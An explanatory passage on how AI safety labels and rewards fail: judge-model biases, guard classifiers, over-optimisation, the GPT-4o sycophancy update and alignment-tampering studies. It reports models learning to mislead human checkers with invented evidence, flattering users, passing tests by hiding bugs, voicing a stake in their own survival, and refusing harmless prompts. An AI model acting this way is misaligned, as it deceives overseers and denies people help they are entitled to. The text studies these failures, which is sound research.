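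Good examples also worked when added in the final 1% of pretraining. With 500 million tokens of them, about a tenth of the original amount, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model, though it reduced the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

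### Reasons for caution

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. Models trained on ordinary text picked it 45% of the time, and models trained with added bad examples picked it 51% of the time. Both rates are close to chance, so these models may have no clear tendency. This weakens the claim that stories about dangerous AI taught the models to behave badly. The drop to 31% after filtering is harder to explain as guessing. But the filter also removed much harmless discussion of AI, and a model that knows less about the subject may just pick the action that sounds more decent.

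The 9% result is far from chance, but the training resembled the test. Tice and colleagues produced an average of about 2,800 good examples for each article-based scenario, many describing an AI system that considers the bad option and rejects it. The drop to 6% on the textbook-based scenarios is good evidence that the model did more than memorise answers. But a single model wrote both sets of scenarios, and its aligned options may share a tone that another model can learn to recognise.

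Choosing between two written actions is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, where nobody lists the options. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured tendencies rather than the ability to carry out a harmful plan, which models of this size mostly lack. *Alignment midtraining for animals*, a 2026 paper on using similar training to instil a chosen value, describes a relevant finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Standard post-training made their model behave safely on chat-like prompts, but its misalignment persisted on tasks it carried out as an agent. The researchers could prevent the misalignment with documents written like pretraining text, which supports the idea that such documents shape behaviour.

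Tice and colleagues trained each version once, because each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor. Their error ranges cover different wordings of the questions, so they don't show how much a second pretraining run would differ. Other researchers, though, have found that training is fairly stable from run to run. The post-training included no reinforcement learning and wasn't aimed at reducing deception, so a company that trained directly against deception might close much of the 25-point gap.

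In another test, the good examples did not protect a model from the effects of later training on narrowly harmful data, which can make its behaviour worse in unrelated areas.

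## Safety labels written by other models

A judge model can compare two replies in seconds, and it spares people from reading harmful text. But because it judges every pair the same way, a model that misjudges one kind of request can mislabel every example of it, while a careless human rater spoils only a few thousand labels in a large dataset.

### From written principles to preference pairs

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known version of this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful reply, and a language model applied them in two stages.

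The self-revision stage produces demonstrations, not comparisons between replies. The developers took a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. They had it criticise each reply against one principle and rewrite it, then repeated this with other principles. Finally, they fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies.

The preference stage is where a model replaces the rater. Suppose a user asks how to find out where a partner goes at night. The model writes two replies. Reply A explains how to install a hidden tracking app, while reply B declines and suggests how to raise the worry with the partner. The judge model receives the question, both replies and a principle, and has to answer "A" or "B". The probability q that it assigns to B becomes the label, and a reward model trains on the pair with

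loss = −[q × log P(B beats A) + (1 − q) × log P(A beats B)]

If q is 80%, the loss is lowest when the reward model also gives B an 80% chance of winning, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means scoring B about 1.4 points higher than A. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as it would use scores learned from people. When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason in writing before answering, its probabilities bunched near 0 and 1. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap between any two scores to about 0.4 points or less.

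People still supplied about 135,000 comparisons of helpfulness, while the judge model supplied about 183,000 of harmlessness. People also wrote the principles and many of the hostile prompts, but they did not have to judge which of two replies was more harmful.

If the judge treats questions about tracking a partner as ordinary relationship advice, it makes the same mistake as the labeller who marked such requests safe, and it may prefer reply A every time.

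### The early case for parity

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback by training one model on preferences from people and another on preferences from an off-the-shelf language model. Human evaluators then either compared both models with one that had received only supervised fine-tuning, or judged whether each reply was harmless.

| Human verdict on the finished model | AI feedback | Human feedback |
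|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 63% | 64% |
| Reply judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

In the final evaluation, people judged the fine-tuned model's replies harmless 64% of the time, so the result does not rest only on another model's judgment.

However, matching these human labels is a modest standard, because the dialogue preferences came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had agreed with the company's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. Needless refusals also count as successes in the harmlessness figure.

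### Small questions in place of one verdict

When a judge model simply prefers B, nobody can tell whether it misread the request, misread the reply or applied the principle badly. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the judgment more specific in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Their judge estimates the probability that each of several short statements about a reply is true, such as that it refuses, apologises or lectures the user. The reward is

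reward = helpfulness score + Σ weight(i) × P(statement i is true)

The developers fit the weights to a small set of replies that their policy already ranks. If they decide that refusals should no longer include lectures, they can change a rule and refit the weights instead of relabelling thousands of pairs. They reported a score of 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe replies with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. They still rely on a language model to assess whether each statement is true.

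Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, stored those small decisions so others could inspect them. Llama 3.3 70B assigned each prompt a topic and answered nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the reply was mainly a refusal. Eight fixed rules turned the answers into one of five verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts decided which reply was better.

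One prompt asked for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. Reply A discussed some examples, and reply B declined. Llama had recorded that the topic was harmless and that only B was a refusal, so the rules labeled A "helpful compliance" and B an "unjustified refusal", and ranked A above B. Someone who disagrees with the label can find the recorded answer or rule that produced it.

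Llama's recorded answers were often wrong when compared with human answers. Six people answered the same questions about 200 prompts, and their most common answer served as the reference. In 43 cases, Llama's answer was that the user wanted step-by-step instructions when the reference answer was different, and it never made the opposite mistake. It also gave no usable answers for eight prompts, all among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, because it refused or offered support instead of classifying them. Those replies would be reasonable for a person in distress, but they leave a dataset with fewer labels on a subject where labels matter a great deal.

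Lyu and Rahmani also compared the rules with verdicts they got by asking the same Llama model directly. The two methods picked opposite winners in 93 of 443 pairs, or 21%. Models trained on either set of labels refused about 85% of toxic prompts. But the model trained on the direct verdicts refused 45.6% of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, compared with 40.5% for the model trained on the rule-based labels. Nobody checked which method's labels were more accurate, and the 443 pairs were selected using the rules, so the comparison doesn't fairly test which method is better. It does show that the way developers question a judge can change how the trained model behaves.

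Explicit rules can also be wrong. If someone asks how to do something dangerous and the reply offers a safe alternative without refusing, the reply gets the lowest of the five verdicts in Lyu and Rahmani's rules, "harmful compliance". A flat refusal ranks second. The yes-or-no questions don't cover whether the information in the reply is harmful.

### Guard classifiers and the labels that experts never see

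A guard classifier screens requests before they reach a chatbot, or replies before they reach the user. Developers also use guards to label training data, so a guard's mistakes can end up in other models. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained mainly on labels that a language model wrote or confirmed.

They began with 1.9 million examples from existing safety datasets and had GLM-5.1, a large language model, label each one again. For every example, it wrote out its reasoning, the user's intent, the type of risk and a safety label. What happened next depended on whether its label matched the original:

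| GLM-5.1's safety label | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Matches the original | Kept without expert review |
| Differs, and three more attempts agree on a new label | Sent to experts, who confirm the change or remove the example |
| Differs, and three more attempts disagree | Marked "borderline" |

This saves expert time, but experts never see an example that the original labeller and GLM-5.1 both got wrong. Suppose each source is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no labels. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the examples, and about 1.2% of the labels kept without review are wrong. If 80% of each source's mistakes are shared with the other, that figure rises to 8.3%. This overlap is plausible if a similar language model produced the original labels, or if the same alarming words lead both sources to the wrong label.

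Liu and colleagues trained a guard with 4 billion parameters on a balanced set of 811,897 examples. They then had the guard answer each example three times and trained it further on those it got wrong every time. Some of these examples are hard, but others may be mislabeled, in which case the extra training teaches the guard the error. The extra training raised the average score only from 0.860 to 0.864. Preference training on examples that the guard got right only some of the time raised it to 0.878.

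These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The finished guard averaged 0.886 on ten benchmarks of requests and 0.870 on seven benchmarks of replies. Qwen3Guard, with twice as many parameters, averaged 0.852 and 0.863. Individual scores ranged from about 0.70 on one collection of user requests to 1.00 on two others.

As with web filters, a guard model's precision falls when harm is rare. A guard with 88% precision and recall on a benchmark where half the examples are harmful would have only about 7% precision if 1% of real requests were harmful.

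### Presuming that the stronger model wrote the better reply

Olmo 3's developers labelled many of its preference pairs without using a judge. They paired a reply from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size, and labelled the larger model's reply as better. This method is called delta learning because training relies on the difference, or delta, between the two replies rather than on the quality of either.

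Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), who proposed the idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, improved an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred reply and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Preference training raises the probability of one reply relative to the other, so flaws that the two share largely cancel out, whereas imitating a weaker model's replies would be expected to make a stronger model worse. If both replies ramble and only the better one gets the facts right, training on the pair favors accuracy and has little effect on rambling.

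The presumption that the larger model's reply is better is least reliable on harmful requests. If a user asks for a fraudulent email from a bank, the larger model may write a convincing one while the smaller model's attempt is too garbled to fool anybody. The rule then labels the more harmful reply as better because it is more competent. If the larger model refuses, the same rule gives a good label, so its value for safety labelling depends on how often the larger model refuses when it should. Such errors might help explain why the safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model fell during preference training, but a judge model chose some of that model's pairs, and the developers did not test what caused the drop.

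### A training loop run by automated evaluators

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of prompts as well as the labeling. They tested their method, Self-MOA, on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. To separate its effect from that of the models' existing safety training, they first removed most of that training by fine-tuning the models on 15,582 harmful questions and answers.

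The method then runs in rounds. In each round, it takes 1,000 hostile prompts, expands them and disguises their intent. The model being trained writes several replies to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 scores the replies for safety, and another model, UltraLM-13B, scores them for helpfulness. Prompts that drew a harmful but helpful reply become material for later attacks. The method also pairs more helpful replies with less helpful ones and keeps the safety scores of both. Once there are about 1,000 pairs, the model trains on them, with a weight of 0.99 on safety and 0.01 on helpfulness, and later rounds attack the updated model.

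Saha and colleagues compared the result with the same models trained on about 70,000 human-supervised pairs. Self-MOA needed 6 to 11 times fewer pairs. The main result they report is a 12.41% improvement in safety.

| Self-MOA compared with training on human-supervised pairs | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts, automated scores | 17.1% better | 6.75% worse |
| SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark, automated scores | 12.3% better | 7.5% better |
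| Ratings by people | 7.94% better | 2.67% better |

The automated percentages are changes in average scores, not in the share of harmful replies. The evaluators that gave these scores did not label the training pairs, which removes the most obvious circularity. However, two automated evaluators may both give good scores to a reply that sounds responsible and then explains the dangerous part. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the gains show safety as the evaluators define it. The human ratings also suggest an improvement, though a smaller one, and are the best evidence that it is real.

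The experiment doesn't show that AI labels are better than human labels, because Self-MOA's prompts adapted to each model's weaknesses while the human-supervised pairs stayed fixed. Saha and colleagues credit much of the gain to this difference. A fair test would have people and evaluator models label the same adaptive pairs. The 11-fold reduction also covers only the preference pairs, not the 12,400 attack prompts that the loop started with or whatever labels were used to train Llama Guard.

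### Order, length and familiarity

Judge models can prefer a reply for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on general benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer whichever reply comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first reply half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points, and Qwen 3 8B's by 19.2 points. Ignoring ties, Qwen's gap means the order decided at least 38% of its verdicts. If the first reply always won those pairs and half of the rest, it would win 38% + 31% = 69% of the time.

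Randomizing the order of the replies turns position bias into nearly random error. If order alone decides 38% of the pairs, half of those verdicts will be right by luck, so the noise rate is about 19%. Under the exchange rate between noisy and clean labels, 100,000 such labels are worth about 38,000 clean ones, even if the judge labels every other pair correctly. Running the judge twice on each pair, once in each order, and dropping the pairs where its verdict changes removes many of these errors but doubles the number of judge calls.

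Asking a model the same question twice with the options in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for consistency across repeated runs, although both had a position bias of more than 10 points.

Length bias, a preference for longer replies, was a common complaint about earlier judges. Norman and colleagues found almost none in 21 models, with the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length below 0.011 for every model. However, this result comes from one benchmark and one set of instructions. An overall correlation can also miss opposite effects that cancel out, such as a preference for long answers to ordinary questions and short refusals of dangerous ones.

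Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that prefers its own replies may write better ones. One solution is to measure how much more often the judge picks its own replies than people pick them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found a gap of about 10 percentage points for GPT-4 and 25 for an early Claude model, but considered their data too limited to prove a bias. Self-preference matters little when the same model wrote both replies, as in Constitutional AI, but when the judge wrote only one of them, it systematically biases the labels towards the judge's style, including its style of refusing.

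A judge's results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B, which Lyu and Rahmani used for their labels, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on a benchmark of human preferences but twentieth on one with objectively correct answers, where its kappa was only 0.28. None of the three benchmarks was specifically about safety, so a developer who picks a safety judge by its general ranking is assuming that the ranking predicts how well it labels safety, which nobody has established.

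### Safe help that looks like compliance

Some requests are best met with limited help rather than full compliance or a flat refusal. For example, a person who asks how many sleeping pills are too many might get a warning, a helpline number and advice on storing medicine safely. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) call this "safe help" in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. It is one of six categories into which they sorted more than 2 million replies from 13 models.

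Llama 3.1 8B labelled each reply three times, using differently worded instructions, and a panel of judges settled most of the disagreements. To check the final labels, one person labelled 105 replies from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without seeing the automated labels. The person's labels matched the final ones on 72 replies (68.6%), with a kappa of 0.564.

| The person's label | Replies | Same automated label |
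|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarifying question | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Treating quoted text as information, not instructions | 4 | 0 |

Outside safe help, they agreed on 67 of 78 replies, or 86%. Of the 22 safe-help replies on which they disagreed, the automated system labeled 15 as compliance, six as refusal and one as a clarifying question. If a developer trains on such labels, safe help marked as compliance with a dangerous request would be punished, and safe help marked as refusal would be rewarded no more than a bare "I can't help with that".

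The person was sometimes wrong too. Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the disagreements with help from an AI system and found seven replies that the person had labelled safe help although they contained no visible refusal or limit. In 12 others, the person's label fit their written definitions. They therefore treat the result as agreement with one rater, not as the judge's accuracy. Both the person and the judge saw only the reply. A judge used for training would normally see the request as well, so it might do better. Still, the judge missed four-fifths of what the person considered safe help, which is hard to tell from the overall figure of 68.6%.

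### Near-chance verdicts under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports worrying results for safety judges in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful replies. The researchers attacked four models with five methods, using 100 harmful requests. They collected 6,642 human labels and compared them with the verdicts of four specialised safety judges, including Llama Guard 3.

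On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Schwinn and colleagues give the average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the score threshold for calling a reply harmful did not fix the low accuracy. When one judge ranked replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that it placed a harmful reply above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

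Models that judge safety may mislabel replies for several reasons. Attacks can produce strange, broken text unlike the examples the judges learned from, and a judge tested on one model's replies may fail on another's. Some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are also harder to recognise than open violence. Tone can affect judgments too. In earlier research, adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

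The near-chance figure covers replies that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, the only ones people labelled. This filter removed the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and kept StrongREJECT's false alarms, which other judges might well get wrong too. For example, an attack might produce 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals that every judge gets right. A judge that is right about 57% of the remaining 100 would then have an overall accuracy of 95.7%. A judge can therefore score very well in an ordinary validation test even if it is nearly useless on the replies that decide whether an attack worked.

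The result also depends on the human labellers' standards. They counted a reply as harmful if it partly complied, even when its instructions would not work in practice. A judge that looks for usable instructions would disagree with them on such replies without necessarily making a mistake. But Schwinn and colleagues checked 90 of the outside labellers' answers and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful, so random human error is unlikely to explain accuracy this low.

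A judge model's errors can mislead developers about which attacks are dangerous. An attack that tries thousands of variations gives the judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. When Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms in one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate turned out to have the lowest. Training that rewards high scores from the judge can also teach a model to exploit these errors.

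### Agreement without accuracy

Developers often ask several judges for a label and trust it when they all agree. This works well if the judges make independent mistakes. Suppose three judges each have an independent 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. They will all agree on 52% of questions and be right on 98% of those.

Now suppose the judges are still right 80% of the time, but all three get the same 15% of questions wrong and make independent errors on the rest. They now all agree on 86% of questions, and only 83% of their unanimous verdicts are right. Agreement has gone up because the judges make the same mistakes, so a developer who measures only agreement would prefer this panel even though its unanimous verdicts are less reliable.

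Real judges do share mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy on the replies that all the other judges had got wrong. If errors were independent, this would have been about the same as the judge's overall accuracy. For three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, it was only 17% to 30%. On some kinds of harmful request, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently disagreed with people.

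Using one model with several sets of instructions is an even weaker check, because rewording a question can't give the model knowledge it lacks. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, the three versions of the Llama judge agreed with each other more (kappa 0.747) than the final automated labels agreed with the person (0.564), though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first covers far more replies. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) proposes measuring the correlation between judges' errors separately from their accuracy.

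Measuring how correlated the judges' errors are requires human labels on some of the cases where the judges agree. If people review only the disputed cases, as they did for DT-Guard's training data, the mistakes the judges share go uncorrected. Human labels on a random sample of the unanimous verdicts would show how common those mistakes are, and developers can also use these labels to statistically correct a judge's overall error rates.

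## How training against a faulty reward enlarges its errors

A reward model that badly overrates one reply in a thousand can look excellent on a test. Training can still make that reply common, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of any reply that scores highly, whether the reply is good or the reward model overrates it. A model that tries more replies during training also finds more overrated ones.

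### Picking the best of n replies

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward. The model writes n replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of the replies follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true quality plus a random error that follows the same curve. The scores are right on average, but the winner's score is usually too high, because a lucky error helps a reply to win. By a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use for this case, a reply's expected quality is

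score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so on average half of the winner's score is quality and half is error.

Suppose the reward model also has a rare flaw. One reply in 1,000 opens with a responsible-sounding warning and then gives dangerous instructions. Its true quality is −3, but the reward model scores it 10. This raises the average error by only 0.013 points, and subtracting 0.013 from every score would make the reward exactly right on average again without changing which reply scores highest.

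| Replies to choose from (invented figures) | Winner's score, no flaw | Winner's quality, no flaw | Winner's quality, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −1.1 |

With random error alone, choosing from more replies keeps improving quality, though only half as fast as the scores rise. With the flaw, a batch of 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one of the dangerous ones, which then gets the highest score. The average score of the chosen reply rises to about 8, so a developer who watched only the scores would see steady progress. Someone who read 100 random replies would have about a 10% chance of finding a dangerous one.

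### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation begins where the reward model's scores keep rising but true quality falls. Finding that point takes far more labels than people can supply, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used 90,000 of the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

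They measured the amount of optimisation as a distance d from the starting model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 replies gives a divergence of 5.9 and a distance of 2.4. The gain in gold score, R, followed one of two curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

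Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the errors then reduce it. (This β is not the drift penalty's weight, which has the same letter.) If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 replies to choose from, and then fall. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000.

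In their account, random error makes α smaller than you would expect from the reward model's own scores, while β mostly comes from replies unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to answers that are already far too long.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels improved the results substantially, while training on the same labels four times made no difference. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced how much it gained but hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

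Direct preference methods such as DPO have the same problem, even though they use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods' results when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for reply length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

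The 2022 figures come from GPT-3 models, so the shape of the curves matters more now than the numbers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then used each small model to choose from up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts.

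The best gain that each reward model could achieve grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The logarithm itself fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

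where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. A developer who collects more labels can let the model drift further, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

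The trend persisted when 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. But those errors were random and fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, so the result doesn't cover a labeller who consistently misses the same kind of fault. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted replies that a model had already written, rather than training a language model on the scores. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to write replies that it would almost never have written before training, and reward models are least reliable on such replies.

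### Approval from people who can't check

In these experiments the gold model is right by definition, but real human raters can be wrong in ways that a model learns to exploit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, made-up reasoning and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the strategies that raise a reward without raising quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier research found people approve flawed replies when the replies are assertive, long or sycophantic.

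Training can amplify even a slight preference for agreement among raters. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good replies 55 times in 100. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the agreeable reply 0.2 points higher. If the starting model wrote either reply half the time and the drift penalty is 0.1, training raises the odds of the agreeable reply by a factor of about 7.4. The fully trained model then writes it 88% of the time.

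Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model also makes people worse at spotting its wrong answers. They gave 35 freelancers three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long story, and ten students ten minutes to check a program. The evaluators saw work from before and after reinforcement learning. For the stories, the reward came from a model trained either on people's judgments of similar answers or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

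| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers themselves became barely more accurate. The students kept up their effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote. On the stories, the trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments.

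However, the training setup had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The answering model saw only the beginning of each story, which left out the information it needed in about 86% to 88% of cases. As a result, it could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not reflect whether its answers were correct. They reran the version with general preferences using a newer model, gave the answering model and the reward model the full stories, and had the answering model reason in writing first. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%.

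Even when the critics put the missing-text faults back, the newer model did not gain reward at the expense of accuracy, which suggests that the original result depended on the older model too. But they reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. Chandna and colleagues also accept that, in general, training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when nobody can check the answer than of what normal training does. Safety labelling is sometimes close to this, because raters may be as rushed as the workers at Sama said they were, or may not know enough chemistry to tell whether a reassuring answer about mixing two cleaning products is correct.

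### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings often help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

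A small change in reward weights can determine whether training makes flattery rarer or more common. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward but 2 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings are multiplied by 0.4 and added to the main reward, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points lower overall, and training makes it rarer. At a weight of 0.6, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training makes it more common.

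OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. But the company judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

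OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The account gives no figures for how much each change contributed, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over it, even when user trials look good.

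### A bias that travels with quality

Training can strengthen an unwanted behaviour even if every rater picks the better reply. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering*. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good reply that mentioned "AI" or a poor reply that didn't. Then they put it through ordinary preference training. The model wrote four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst for each prompt formed a preference pair.

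Only the chosen reply mentioned AI in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 0.12%. The judge didn't favour the word itself, because when Hahm and colleagues showed it pairs of replies that differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, it chose the one without the word 79.4% of the time. People who labelled replies in the same way produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. The raters were choosing for quality, but a preference label doesn't record the reason for a choice, so the reward model learned to favour the word as well as quality.

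Before preference training, 19.4% of the model's replies to test prompts mentioned AI. Afterwards all of them did, with both reinforcement learning and DPO. Picking the best of 16 replies raised the rate from 20% to 60% without further training of the language model. This selection also strengthened nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

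Four outside reward models strengthened the model's bias toward the word "AI", even though they scored replies with the word lower than matched replies without it. This happened because the model's own replies were better when they contained the word. The bias did not grow when replies with and without the word were about equally good, but even a small difference in quality raised it from 11.0% to 33.2%.

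A biased model can also bias others through its data. Hahm and colleagues used its preference pairs to train two models that did not link the word "AI" with quality. The share of replies that mentioned AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In a separate test, a dataset in which 5% of the pairs favoured the word was enough to produce the effect.

Checking the labels for errors would find nothing wrong, as with the image sizes in MSSBench. A developer whose model writes its safest replies in a preachy tone could make it preachier in the same way. But Hahm and colleagues created the link between bias and quality on purpose, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. They propose detecting it by checking whether a model's replies fall into two distinct groups with different rewards, but this method had a false-positive rate of 56%.

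### Tests that accept the wrong program

Automatic tests don't depend on human tastes, but people write them, and the tests can be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. In separate reviews of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

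Some tests were strict enough to reject correct programs, and others checked too little to catch incomplete ones. Some instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour or left out requirements that the tests enforced. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

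The estimate concerns a benchmark for comparing finished models, so it only suggests what faults the tests used in training may have. Developers may write or select those tests more or less carefully. If training tests have similar faults, the effect depends on the fault. A test that rejects every correct program mostly wastes computing, since no attempt earns a reward. A test that checks too little can reward wrong programs, which trains the model to produce more of them. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts fix a bug, 10% merely hide its symptoms, and both kinds pass. Five in six of the rewarded attempts then only hide symptoms, so training mainly strengthens that habit, which may spread to other tasks.

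A safety test can fail in the same way. A program that looks for the phrase "I can't help with that" would reward a reply that begins with those words and then explains how to pick the neighbour's lock.

### What the remedies achieve

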